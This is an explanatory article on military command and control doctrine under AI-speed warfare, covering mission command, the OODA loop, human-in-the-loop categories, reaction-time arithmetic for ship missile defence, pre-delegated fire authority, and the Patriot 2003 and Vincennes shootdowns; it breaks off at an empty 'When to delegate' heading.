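# Command and control doctrine when AI acts faster than orders can reach human commanders

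## Command, control and the human role in the use of weapons

Command and control is the authority to direct military forces and the means of directing and adjusting what they do. Armed forces set out how they exercise it in doctrine, the official guidance that officers study in peacetime and apply on operations. Much of that doctrine assumes that a commander can learn of an event, decide what to do, and get an order to the right unit while the order is still useful. Weapons and software that use artificial intelligence (AI) strain this assumption because they can act at what is known as machine speed, finishing an attack before a person has received, assessed and answered a report of it.

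Command is the authority to direct a force. Under the U.S. Army's manual on the subject, *Mission Command* (2019), it belongs to an individual, never to a headquarters, and that individual answers for whatever the unit does or fails to do. Commanders may delegate authority to a subordinate, but not responsibility. Control is more mechanical, and covers the orders, map boundaries, timetables and reports through which a commander keeps the force working towards the same end. An officer who has command but no control still has the authority to give orders, but cannot find out whether they were carried out.

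### How orders and reports travel

Suppose a division commander wants to control a bridge by dawn. The commander tells the staff, the officers who handle intelligence, operations, supply and so on, what should happen and why. The staff works out routes, timings and fire support and writes an order for the brigades. In the US Army, this order has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. Each brigade commander decides what the order means for that brigade and has the brigade's staff write an order for the battalions. The process repeats at battalion, company and platoon until orders reach the soldiers who will walk onto the bridge.

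Reports move up the same chain of command. A platoon leader radios a description of the far bank, the company passes on a summary, and each headquarters above combines it with other reports before its own commander sees it. *Command and Control*, a 1996 U.S. Marine Corps manual, treats this feedback as the real meaning of control. A commander acts, learns from the feedback how far the result differs from the goal, and adjusts. According to the manual, each step in the chain slightly distorts and delays a report, so one that was valuable when the platoon leader sent it may mislead by the time a general reads it.

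Orders called rules of engagement also limit violence by stating when, where and against whom a force may use its weapons. According to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine*, these rules take account of law and policy but do not fully state either, and they leave intact each person's legal right to self-defence. A unit therefore receives guidance from above on both what to achieve and the force it may use to achieve it.

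### Mission command

Mission command (in German, *Auftragstaktik*, roughly "mission tactics") is a method of command in which the superior states the purpose and the limits, and subordinates decide how to achieve that purpose. It began in Prussia after Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806. The officers who reformed the army, including Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, came to see that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond faster if they were allowed to act on what they saw. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, promoted the idea. The army practised it in the wars of 1864, 1866 and 1870, and it entered the German regulations of 1888. Moltke wanted commanders to issue only the most essential orders. He thought a commander who kept intervening in person took over other people's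 work and soon had more than he could do.

Mission command developed partly because of distance. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces it to the long distances and high speeds of nineteenth-century war, which made it impractical to run a battle from the centre. McGiffin (2024), in *Mission (Command) Complete*, gives a similar account of American practice: commanders and their staffs were too remote from their scouts and troops, so authority had to move down to leaders nearer the fighting. Under the US Army's 1905 Field Service Regulations, officers were to avoid detailed instructions whenever an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change in the meantime. They were to stress the object and leave the means open. Mission command was therefore already a remedy for late orders, because a subordinate who knew the purpose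 could act before the messenger arrived.

The US Army now lists seven principles of mission command: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. The most important here is commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, key tasks and desired end state that guides subordinates when no further orders come. The Army wants it no longer than a brief paragraph, and wants soldiers two levels down to be able to remember it. Its manual uses General Ulysses Grant's April 1864 letter to General William Sherman as a model. Grant told Sherman to break up the Confederate army opposite him and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could reach, but left him free to carry out the plan "in your own way".

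Initiative is action a subordinate takes within that intent without waiting for an order, or against an order that no longer fits the situation. The Army calls it disciplined because subordinates should first ask whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. They report before acting if they have time and can communicate. Otherwise, the manual treats acting as a duty. When American paratroopers landed scattered across Sicily in July 1943, small groups attacked whatever enemy positions they found nearby, cut communication lines and set up roadblocks. The most exaggerated German reports put the paratroopers' number at ten times the true figure.

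None of this works without mutual trust. Commanders delegate more to people whose judgement they have seen, and subordinates take risks only if they believe the commander will stand by them afterwards. This trust grows slowly through shared training and a common professional language. Commanders who trust subordinates to use their initiative also have to accept some honest mistakes, preferably in training.

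NATO summarises the method as centralised intent and decentralised execution. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* raises the fair objection that writers often turn this into centralised planning, or centralised control, with decentralised execution. Subordinates carry out the plan in any army, including Russia's, so this version does not distinguish the method from any other. The method is distinctive only if the centre sets nothing but the intent and subordinates make the plan as well as carry it out.

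### Detailed command, and when it is the right choice

Under the opposite approach, detailed command, the commander keeps close control, orders specify the method as well as the goal, information flows mainly up and down the chain of command, and success depends on strict obedience. The Marine Corps manual quotes the historian Martin van Creveld, who says that an organisation without the information its task requires can either process more information or redesign itself and the task to need less. Detailed command takes the first option and mission command takes the second. AI reopens this choice because it greatly increases how much information a headquarters can process.

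Before 1940, the French doctrine of "methodical battle" relied on careful synchronisation under senior commanders, which required excellent communications and an equally deliberate enemy. Between 10 and 20 May 1940, the German army repeatedly forced situations that needed quick decisions at every level, which the French system could not produce. The Marine Corps makes the same point with a fictional lieutenant, Connors, whose battalion runs to a timetable. The orders she receives keep arriving too late. When she reports that the hill she is about to attack is deserted, her company tells her to wait for the scheduled bombardment anyway.

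Looser control is not always better. Some tasks leave little room for improvisation, and the U.S. Army lists breaching an obstacle, landing troops by helicopter and crossing a river among those that may need central control. In the German campaign of 1940, columns moving through the Ardennes depended on exact march tables, but some commanders ignored their assigned routes. On the second day, General von Kleist blamed the resulting trouble on independent decisions by junior leaders and threatened offenders with the death penalty. A few days later, at the Meuse, the same army needed those leaders to act on their own. The U.S. Army also attributes the German victory partly to French weaknesses, which is a reason not to credit it to the method of command alone.

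Practice also falls short of doctrine. While the Army was rewriting its manual, Joint Base Langley-Eustis reported that General Stephen Townsend had admitted that many soldiers found mission command "confusing or insincere". Some of the confusion was about terminology. The Army had been using "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and a set of computer systems, and the new manual restored "command and control" as the general term, according to *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019). The Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence on 30 June 2026, but Stenson (2026) reported in *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* that its staff and functions were moving elsewhere in the Army and that the doctrine would remain.

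### The OODA loop

Discussions of speed in command nearly always start from the OODA loop, a model that US Air Force colonel John Boyd first used to explain air combat. It describes decision-making in conflict as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. A fighter pilot sees an aircraft turn, works out what the turn means, chooses a response and makes it. The response changes the situation, and the cycle begins again. The side that completes the cycle faster gains with each pass, because the slower side is reacting to circumstances that no longer exist. The advantage depends on relative speed, so slowing the opponent down works as well as speeding up.

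Boyd put great weight on orientation, the step in which people use training, experience, culture and analysis to interpret what they have observed, though popular versions of his loop tend to leave out this emphasis. A force that orients badly will do the wrong thing each time, however quickly it goes round the loop. The U.S. Marine Corps accordingly tells its officers to aim for meaningful as well as rapid action, and to wait when the situation calls for patience.

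McGiffin observes that the model leaves out communication. This omission hardly affects a pilot, or a tank crew whose members find the enemy, talk to one another, decide and fire from inside one vehicle. It matters much more in a large force, where the sensor, headquarters and weapon may be in different places and every link between them takes time. A large force also runs many loops at once, at different speeds. A missile battery may complete several loops while the headquarters above it is still orienting.

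### Where the human stands

The common shorthand for human involvement in weapons comes from such a loop. It applies to an engagement, meaning one use of weapons, or one cyber or electronic attack, against a target or group of targets. If a human is in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. If a human is on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. If humans are out of the loop, no one can intervene in time.

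These categories are less fixed than they look, because they depend on whether a human has time to intervene. A supervisor with an abort button is on the loop when an engagement takes a minute, but the same supervisor is out of the loop if the next one takes half a second.

US policy instead distinguishes weapons mainly by whether an operator selects the target. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without ...", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). This includes weapons that a supervisor can override. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that a semi-autonomous weapon may engage only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Group selection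 leaves some room for interpretation, because the operator may have chosen a kind of formation and left the machine to find it.

The Phalanx gun on American warships is a familiar autonomous weapon. In its automatic mode, it finds and tracks incoming missiles with its own radar and fires on them while the crew supervises. The Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomy allowed such human-supervised systems to defend crewed ships and bases against attacks too sudden or too numerous for people to handle one by one, provided the systems did not select humans as targets.

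A decision-support system, by contrast, analyses information or recommends targets and plans, and leaves the decision to a person. An early example is SAGE, the computer network that the United States built in the late 1950s to direct its air defences. According to the think tank CNAS (2021), SAGE combined reports from many radars into tracks of approaching aircraft and highlighted the defences within range of each. Human operators then gave the order to engage. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes software that merges sensor data into a single picture for commanders and recommends nothing, though it can still influence what they decide. A system's category can also change over time. SAGE later sent updates to the weapons without a person in between.

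Soldiers and machines also get opposite instructions for when they lose contact with headquarters. The U.S. Army expects a soldier who has lost contact to use initiative and depart from orders that no longer fit. In the same 2012 directive, the Department of Defense barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lost contact from choosing targets an authorised operator had not already selected. The difference is reasonable because the soldier has training, an understanding of the commander's purpose and a career that depends on the result. But it means that armed forces cannot give a machine mission command merely by permitting it to fire.

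Mission command dealt with orders that arrived too late by relying on a person at the point of contact who knew the commander's intent, could see what was happening and had time to act. When a salvo of missiles or hostile software can decide an engagement within seconds, even the watch officer on the spot may not have time to act. Moving authority further down the hierarchy does not help if nobody there can use it before the engagement is over.

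## Why an order can arrive too late

An order is too late if it reaches a weapon after the last moment at which using the weapon would make a difference. Working out whether this will happen is mostly a matter of addition. A force has to sense the threat, report it to whoever has the authority to act, decide, transmit the order and act on it. All five steps must fit between the moment the force can first detect the threat and the last useful moment:

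t(sense) + t(report) + t(decide) + t(transmit) + t(act) ≤ t(available)

The left-hand side depends mostly on the defender's equipment, procedures and people. The attacker strongly influences the right-hand side, and can shrink it by choosing a faster weapon or one that stays hidden longer.

### A missile over the horizon

The arithmetic is easiest to follow for a warship attacked by a missile flying just above the waves. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a low missile until it is close. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) lists this shorter line of sight among the advantages of flying low. A radar first has a clear line to the missile at a distance of roughly 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height) kilometres, with both heights in metres. The constant allows for the slight bending of radar waves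 in the atmosphere.

Suppose a radar stands 20 m above the sea and a missile flies at 5 m. The radar horizon is then 4.12 × (√20 + √5), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 m/s, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in 92 seconds. One flying at 1,000 m/s takes 28 seconds.

The ship cannot use all of this time, because its interceptor needs time to reach the missile and cannot hit one that is too close. Smith (2010), in *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPS*, gives the short-range interceptor on an American destroyer a speed of Mach 3.5 and a minimum range of 1.5 km. If it flew at about 1,200 m/s from the moment of launch, an assumption that favors the ship, the ship would have to launch within about 86 seconds after the slower missile appears, or 25 seconds after the faster one does.

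Boord and Hoffman's *Missile Defense Problem* uses a reaction time of ten seconds between detection and launch in one worked example. Evidence of how long the human decision takes comes from the Red Sea, where the Houthi movement in Yemen began attacking ships in late 2023. The captain of the destroyer USS Mason told the television programme 60 Minutes that he could see a ballistic missile one to two minutes out and had 9 to 15 seconds to choose what to do, according to Rev's *Inside Look at U.S. Navy Response to Houthi Red Sea Attacks Transcript*. Those missiles came from high altitude rather than low over the water, but the figure is a fair guide to how fast a practised officer and crew can decide.

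If the captain takes 12 seconds and the equipment takes ten, the ship fires 22 seconds after the missile appears. The captain then has a minute to spare against the slower missile, which is still 21 km away, but only three seconds against the faster one.

If the captain must instead ask a headquarters ashore, we assume 20 seconds to describe the situation by voice, the same 12 seconds for a decision and 10 seconds to pass back the answer. These times are optimistic, since they require a senior officer who is free to talk and already following events. The ship now fires after 52 seconds, which is still soon enough to stop the slower missile, then 12 km away, but the faster missile would have hit the ship 24 seconds earlier.

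Even a decision that arrives in time can leave no chance for a second shot. If the ship fired at the faster missile after only the ten seconds its equipment needs, the interceptor would meet it about eight seconds later. If it missed, the crew would have about seven seconds to notice and fire again. Adding the captain's 12 seconds leaves less than half a second, which is too little. In one of Smith's examples, a single interceptor has a 71% chance of destroying the incoming missile, which is the product of the chances of detecting it, engaging it, hitting it and destroying it once hit. If a second attempt had the same odds, independently of the first, the missile's chance of getting through would fall from 29% to about 8%. The captain's 12 seconds also allow time to check that the object on the radar really is a missile, but they use up so much of the available time that navies let some ship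 defences fire automatically.

Some missiles may leave no time for an order. Ships may get as little as ten seconds' warning of a low-flying hypersonic missile, according to a US Navy request for research reproduced in HigherGov's *Extending the Surveillance Horizon for Improved Ship Self-Defense Against Hypersonic Cruise Missiles*. The equipment delay in Boord and Hoffman's example would use up that time before anyone had spoken. According to the Navy request, crews would have several minutes against a hypersonic vehicle that re-enters the atmosphere on a ballistic path, longer than the one to two minutes the Mason's captain had against Houthi ballistic missiles.

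The Navy proposed gaining time by putting the radar on an aircraft. By the formula above, a radar at 10,000 m has a line of sight to the same sea-skimming missile about 420 km away, which is seven minutes' flight at 1,000 m/s. But the radar would still have to pick out a small, very fast object that may be surrounded by plasma, which the Navy called extremely challenging. The aircraft would also have to send its report to the ship over a link that could fail.

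A crew can have enough time to respond and still act too late, even when no distant headquarters is involved. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired an Exocet missile at the frigate USS Stark from 22.5 nautical miles away, about two minutes before impact. According to the history site Station HYPO, a lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact. A minute later the tactical action officer, who was directing the ship's weapons, had the last-resort gun put on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody passed the report to that officer, and the missile struck seconds later.

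The Red Sea crews did better, though sometimes narrowly. One destroyer used its last-resort gun against a cruise missile only a mile away, about five seconds from impact at 300 m/s. A headquarters that cannot take part in the last minute of an engagement may still have hours to help the ship prepare. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the deputy commander of US forces in the region, described this kind of help for the destroyer USS Stockdale. He said the crew used analysis from a local headquarters at least three times to adjust their radar and tactics in the six to nine hours before the ship came under threat (Defense One, 2025).

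### When there are too many targets

An attack can outpace human operators through numbers as well as speed. If sixty drones approach a base and an operator needs ten seconds to examine each one and decide what to do, the decisions take 600 operator-seconds. If the base has 90 seconds to act, it needs seven operators (600 ÷ 90, rounded up). With six operators, six drones arrive before anyone has examined them, and a single operator can examine only nine of the sixty.

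None of the drones has to be fast. A propeller drone flying at 50 m/s, a speed a light aircraft could match, covers only 4.5 km in those 90 seconds.

Seven operators is also the minimum, because it assumes that they divide the drones perfectly, never examine the same one twice, do not slow down, and can each decide alone. If a single commander has to approve every shot and takes ten seconds over each, the sixty decisions take ten minutes however many operators there are. Doubling the number of drones doubles the number of decisions, and an attacker can often add drones more easily than the defender can add operators. A Houthi drone could cost about $10,000, according to CBS News' *U.S. Navy three-star admiral discusses the mission*, whereas training an operator takes months.

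Whether an order arrives in time depends on how many targets arrive together. The destroyer USS Carney faced twelve attack drones and two cruise missiles over ten hours, according to Task & Purpose. At ten seconds each, they would have taken less than two and a half minutes of the crew's attention, although each decision still had to be quick. An attacker who wants to overload a crew will bunch the weapons together. Boord and Hoffman describe a raid in which missiles arrive from different directions at the same time, so the defenders cannot deal with them one after another.

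Monthly totals are a poor guide to a crew's load for the same reason. Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones at Ukraine in October 2025, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. That averages about 170 a day across a large country with many air-defence crews. The load on any one crew depends on how many drones cross its sector in the same few minutes, which an average doesn't show.

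Attackers run short of attention too. CSIS estimates that hitting one target with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers through its onboard camera, takes three to six people. Besides the pilot, someone watches the sensors and signs of jamming, an engineer prepares the explosive, and a commander decides whether to strike. Sixty simultaneous strikes would therefore occupy 180 to 360 people. This gives both sides a reason to reduce the human attention each weapon needs, even where no single engagement is especially fast.

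### When the link fails

An order may also be late because it cannot get through. Jamming, a hill, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the connection between an operator and a drone, and the delay then has no upper limit. When the connection works, transmission is rarely slow. Even relaying a message through a satellite in geostationary orbit, some 36,000 km up, adds only about a quarter of a second. Faster staff work cannot make up for a lost connection. A drone may circle above a parked truck for an hour and never receive the order to strike, even though its commander made the decision long before.

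CSIS calls the communications link the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Most of them need a continuous connection to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire, and they crash or drift off course if they lose it. A link that works for 95% of the month may still be down for the few minutes when the commander needs it, because the enemy can switch on a jammer just as the attack begins.

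Congestion can delay an order even when the link survives. In a fictional scenario from the Modern War Institute, two Scale AI employees imagine robot dogs guarding a divisional command post. On a quiet night, each robot transmits 288 kilobytes an hour. If it detects a possible person nearby, this rises to 720 gigabytes an hour, 2.5 million times as much. The numbers are invented, but reports would plausibly multiply at the moment of contact, when orders are most urgent. The division in the story also deliberately restricts and reroutes its own network traffic to confuse the enemy about its identity and composition, which makes the congestion worse.

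A delayed order can be more dangerous than a missing one. Suppose a headquarters orders a strike on a bridge, but the link drops and friendly troops cross it before the order arrives. A soldier who receives the order can see the troops and question it, whereas a machine that treats the order as new may carry it out.

### From seconds to weeks

Most military decisions have longer deadlines than missile defence does. The cybersecurity vendor CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time between an intruder's first access to a network and their move to another system. The U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes the air tasking order, which assigns missions to aircraft for a day. The U.S. Air Force's *Human machine teaming in battle management* reports how long people in an experiment took to draw up courses of action, the plans from which a commander chooses.

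| Activity | Sourced figure | Can it end before an order arrives? |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal missile defence | 10 seconds to 2 minutes from first sighting to impact for the fastest threats (HigherGov; Rev) | Yes, if the order must come from outside the ship, and sometimes even from its captain |
| Drone fighting | 5 to 10 minutes between the arrival of a scouting drone and an attack (Rev) | The final approach can; a whole raid usually cannot |
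| Cyber defence | 29 minutes to break out on average, 27 seconds at the fastest (CrowdStrike) | In the fastest cases |
| Air battle management | About 19 minutes for people to produce a set of courses of action (U.S. Air Force) | Only if the target is about to move or disappear |
| Air tasking cycle | 72 to 96 hours to prepare an order covering 24 hours (U.S. Air Force) | No, because crews can receive new targets during the day |
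| Campaign planning | Weeks for a past operation, years for some past wars (Modern War Institute) | No |

These figures measure two different things. Those for missiles, drones and cyberattacks show how fast the enemy acts, and so how much time the defender has. Those for air battle management and the air tasking cycle show how long a force takes to do its own work. A staff that needs 19 minutes to write a plan is late only if the enemy does something important in that time.

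Orders from headquarters can arrive in time for only some parts of a drone fight. A rear admiral in the Red Sea told 60 Minutes that an attack tended to come five or ten minutes after a Houthi scouting drone appeared. That is long enough for a headquarters to warn a ship, move an aircraft or change the conditions for opening fire. No headquarters can intervene in the last few seconds of a drone's dive, and often the pilot cannot either if a hill or a jammer has cut the link.

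In cyber defence, it is harder to say whether an order can arrive in time. A person who is awake, at work and authorised to act can read an alert and disconnect a computer in 29 minutes, but probably cannot finish reading the alert in 27 seconds. *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* (Salivio, 2026) describes an intruder who was stealing data within four minutes of getting in. The average breakout, when an intruder reaches a second computer, was 65% faster in 2025 than the year before. But these figures are for criminals, who profit from speed, and a state that wants to spy or prepare for a war may prefer to stay hidden for months. After breakout, an intruder may also need time to find anything worth stealing or breaking, and defenders can use that time.

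In air battle management, the delay lies mainly in staff work. In the Air Force's experiment, people took about 19 minutes to produce a set of courses of action, and only 48% of their options were viable. Software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best system's options were viable. The extra 18 minutes will rarely matter if the target is a bridge, but a mobile missile launcher that fires and drives away within ten minutes will be gone by then.

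Aircrews can strike a newly found target within minutes through what the U.S. Air Force calls dynamic targeting, which covers targets outside the day's plan. The Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016) sets out to correct the belief, common among outsiders, that the air tasking cycle makes an aircraft wait three or four days for permission to bomb something. For planned missions, authority to engage normally rests with the people operating the weapon once senior commanders have approved the order.

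The force issues a new order every day, even though each order follows a four-day cycle, because the cycles overlap. About five orders are in progress at any time: one at the stage of setting objectives, one in detailed planning, one in production, one in execution and one under assessment.

Ground crews need some of those hours to prepare aircraft, and aircrews need some to plan their missions and fly in from distant airfields. Better software may shorten the time it takes to match aircraft to targets, coordinate between services and write the order, though not the flight itself. The Air Force has long wanted to improve these steps. In 2016 Major General Thomas Deale called the 72-hour schedule of the 1991 Gulf War "archaic", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He wanted strike aircraft to take off with only a general idea of where to go and receive their targets near the end of the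 mission. This would keep the orders up to date, but it would also make the mission depend on a radio link close to the enemy, where jamming is most likely.

Some delays in staff work exist for a reason. Watson's *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality* describes layers of review, coordination and authorisation between having a weapon and using it, including the legal duty to distinguish civilians from combatants and to take feasible precautions. Skipping a lawyer's review of the target may do great harm, but on a chart of planning times it would look the same as the harmless saving from no longer waiting for someone to retype a list of coordinates.

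The Modern War Institute scenario similarly saves time on paperwork rather than on the commander's decision. After a night battle wrecks several battalions, the commander takes time to choose which leaders and units to combine into a new one. Software then transfers the personnel, medical and supply records, and the new battalion is ready in one hour instead of eight. This saving is a hope rather than a test result, but paperwork is the right place to look for it. In a campaign, where an operation lasts for weeks, saving seven hours is useful, and the commander can spend one of them deciding whom to put in charge and still act in time.

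## Authority to fire granted in advance

When an engagement will end before an order can arrive, the oldest remedy is pre-delegation. The commander states in advance the conditions under which a crew or a machine may use force, and the crew or machine acts when those conditions hold. Pre-delegation removes two of the five delays that make an order late, reporting and transmission. If the commander gives the authority to a machine, it can also remove the time a person would take to decide.

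A commander who grants authority to fire in advance is deciding about events that have not happened yet. The decision will be only as good as the match between the written conditions and what later appears on radar.

### Weapons control status

The simplest form of this authority is the weapons control status, which sets when air defence crews may fire. An area air defence commander, who runs air defence for a whole theatre of operations, declares a status for a particular area and time. *Air and Missile Defense Operations* (U.S. Army, 2020) defines three statuses. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on orders from a proper higher authority. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, it may fire only at targets it has identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", it may fire at anything it has not positively identified as friendly.

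A crew may shoot down an aircraft that nobody can identify under weapons free, but not under weapons tight. The protection weapons tight gives therefore depends on how the commander defines "hostile". US criteria can include beginning an attack, appearing to be in position for one, or failing to send the right friendly identification code. If a missing code is enough by itself, a friendly pilot with a broken radio is in nearly as much danger under weapons tight as under weapons free.

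Commanders can set a different status for each weapon, block of airspace or type of aircraft, and can vary who must approve a shot. A Patriot battery, which fires long-range missiles from the ground, usually needs an order from a higher headquarters before it engages an aircraft. The crew of an Avenger, a vehicle armed with short-range Stinger missiles, more often identifies an aircraft by eye and fires on standing authority. The guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar bombs also fire on standing authority. The Army allows this because small drones and rockets leave no time to ask for approval. Rules are easier to write for ballistic missiles than for aircraft, because ballistic missiles have a distinctive trajectory, whereas both sides in a war may fly the same type of aircraft.

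When a battery loses all contact with headquarters, the last weapons control status it received stays in force, and its commander takes full responsibility for firing under that status and the existing rules. The Army calls this "autonomous operations", by which it means people working alone, not machines. A battery that loses contact while under weapons free may still be under it after the raid has ended and friendly aircraft are flying home, which is a good reason to give every status an expiry time.

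### Command by negation

The US Navy applies the same idea to its officers. The officer in tactical command of a group of ships hands air defence to one subordinate, anti-submarine warfare to another, and so on. Each acts without asking permission and reports as events unfold. The senior officer follows the reports and intervenes only to forbid an action. The US Navy calls this command by negation, and its allies call it command by veto.

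Suppose the air defence commander sees a missile approaching and reports that the ship is about to engage it. If the ship needed permission, it would have to wait for a reply. Under command by negation, the crew prepares the shot while the report is on its way, and fires unless the senior officer objects. This avoids the wait, but the senior officer may not have time to stop the shot.

If an enemy jams the radio, ships that need permission to fire stop firing, while ships under command by negation keep firing with nobody to veto a mistake. An admiral might prefer the first outcome in a crowded shipping lane and the second during a missile attack.

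*Mission Command and the United States Navy* (Schaub, 2017) disputes senior American officers' description of command by negation as simply the Navy's name for mission command. Schaub, an Army major writing at the Naval War College, argues that the comparison rests on one shared feature, decentralised execution, and ignores differences such as how a force deals with uncertainty. He thinks the Navy's doctrine holds mission command back.

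Mission command and command by negation both let a subordinate act first, so the difference between them may matter little for people when time is short. It matters more for machines, because mission command requires the subordinate to understand the operation's purpose. Command by negation can extend to software without that understanding, since a supervisor can still veto what it does.

### Engagement zones and stored rules

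Authority can also be attached to a place. A base defence zone surrounds an air base and extends only as far as the base's short-range weapons can reach. It has set procedures for entry, exit and identification. In an example from the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), the base commander receives authority to use the base's own air defences inside the zone.

A zone limits where a mistake can happen. It also keeps most harmless aircraft out, so an aircraft inside it is more likely to be a threat. The prohibited airspace over the American submarine bases at Kings Bay and Bangor works the same way in peacetime. With fewer aircraft flying low over the bases, guards can more easily spot one that may be hostile. But zones do little good if friendly pilots do not know the procedures or cannot follow them in a damaged aircraft.

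Warships can store conditions of this kind in software. The best-known example is Aegis, the combat system that links radar, computers and weapons on American cruisers and destroyers. The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat* describes it as highly automated. Aegis operators call the stored rules "doctrine", a much narrower use of the word than usual. A Navy specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, describes doctrine as something people enter by hand to adjust and select the system's automatic reactions.

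A hypothetical rule might be to fire two missiles at any object that is below 30 m, faster than 250 m/s, heading for the ship, inside the north-western sector and not sending a friendly code. Each condition screens out something harmless. The height limit excludes airliners in normal flight, the speed limit excludes helicopters, and the sector limit excludes the area where friendly aircraft are operating.

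The same specification distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. Broadly, in manual operation the crew chooses the target and weapon and orders the shot. In semi-automatic operation the computer does part of this work and a person authorises the result. In automatic operation the system fires at whatever meets the stored conditions, unless someone stops it. A captain might leave aircraft on manual and allow automatic fire only at fast, low objects.

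Work (2021), a former US deputy defence secretary, writes in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* that the automatic modes of Aegis and Patriot exist to cope with raids that would overwhelm human operators. He adds that crews can quickly return both systems to human control, which is especially important when friendly aircraft are nearby.

Patriot crews can also withdraw permission to fire at a single target. The order "engage hold" stops the system from firing automatically at that target but leaves the system in automatic mode. It does not affect missiles already in flight. For those, the crew uses "hold fire", an emergency order to stop them from hitting the target if technically possible.

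The Phalanx gun protects only one ship or site at close range, so an object usually has to come very near before the gun can hit it by mistake. Advance authority is useful only if someone has switched the weapon on. The Stark's last-resort gun, which the crew had only just put on standby, was a Phalanx.

### Patriot in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot's task was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, found that Patriot crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success.

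Patriot batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March, a battery fired at a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, according to The Register (2004). The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The other aircraft was an American F/A-18, which the system misclassified as a ballistic missile. Its pilot, Nathan White, was returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter and the pilot responded by bombing a radar.

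Investigators disagreed about how much to blame the equipment. U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, blamed the Tornado's faulty transponder, the device that answers an electronic "friend or foe" challenge. It found that the Patriot crew had fired in what it believed was self-defence and within the rules of engagement, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The British report also mentioned the failed identification system, but added that the American troops were inexperienced, relied heavily on technology to make decisions and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the aircraft.

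Training contributed too. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of other aircraft had atrophied.

The Defense Science Board found three broader problems. The identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. Patriot batteries received little information from other radars and sometimes had weak links even to their own battalion headquarters. The operating procedure was also largely automatic, and crews were trained to trust the software. The board thought this procedure would be needed against heavy missile attacks, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying.

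The crew that fired on the Tornado was found to have followed the rules, which is troubling for pre-delegation. The crew had authority to fire at an anti-radiation missile, and its equipment wrongly indicated that one was coming. A stricter weapons control status would not have prevented the shot, because even "weapons hold" permits self-defence.

Having a person in the decision did not prevent the Tornado shootdown. According to MIT Technology Review, a Patriot control station displays the computer's conclusions as icons on a screen. Without an independent source of information, an operator who sees a missile icon has little basis for overruling it, and training that encourages trust in the software makes automation bias more likely. The machine made the original error, but people had designed the procedure, neglected known faults in the identification system and, in the Tornado's case,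 fired. The board recommended more operator control, as well as better identification, better links between air defence systems and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its officers made the decision to fire. Research attributes the mistake to cognitive overload. The officers were facing gunboats and what they took to be a hostile aircraft at the same time, near a commercial air route.

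The law made the problem harder because neutral aircraft have a right to fly over international waters and a warship has a right to defend itself. The U.S. Naval Institute explains that these rights are hardest to reconcile when the crew cannot positively identify an approaching aircraft. A crew that waits for certainty may lose its ship, as the Stark's crew nearly did 14 months earlier.

The Navy's investigation found that the Aegis system on the Vincennes had correctly recorded the airliner climbing. Members of the crew, under pressure, misread the data and reported that the plane was descending. With Patriot, the machine's classification was itself wrong, and people acted on it.

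Some work suggests that better software for combining and processing data might have prevented the shootdown. This is plausible, but it supports using software to inform the crew better, not necessarily to fire. An automatic rule that treated any unidentified, approaching aircraft as hostile could have killed the same passengers.

The Vincennes case also shows that human decisions can be wrong. Work cites an analysis of operations in Afghanistan in which mistaken identification caused about half of the civilian casualties inflicted by American forces, and human operators made most of those mistakes. The useful comparison is between a machine's error rate and that of a person with the same few seconds to decide, and two famous disasters are not enough to estimate either rate.

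### When to delegate

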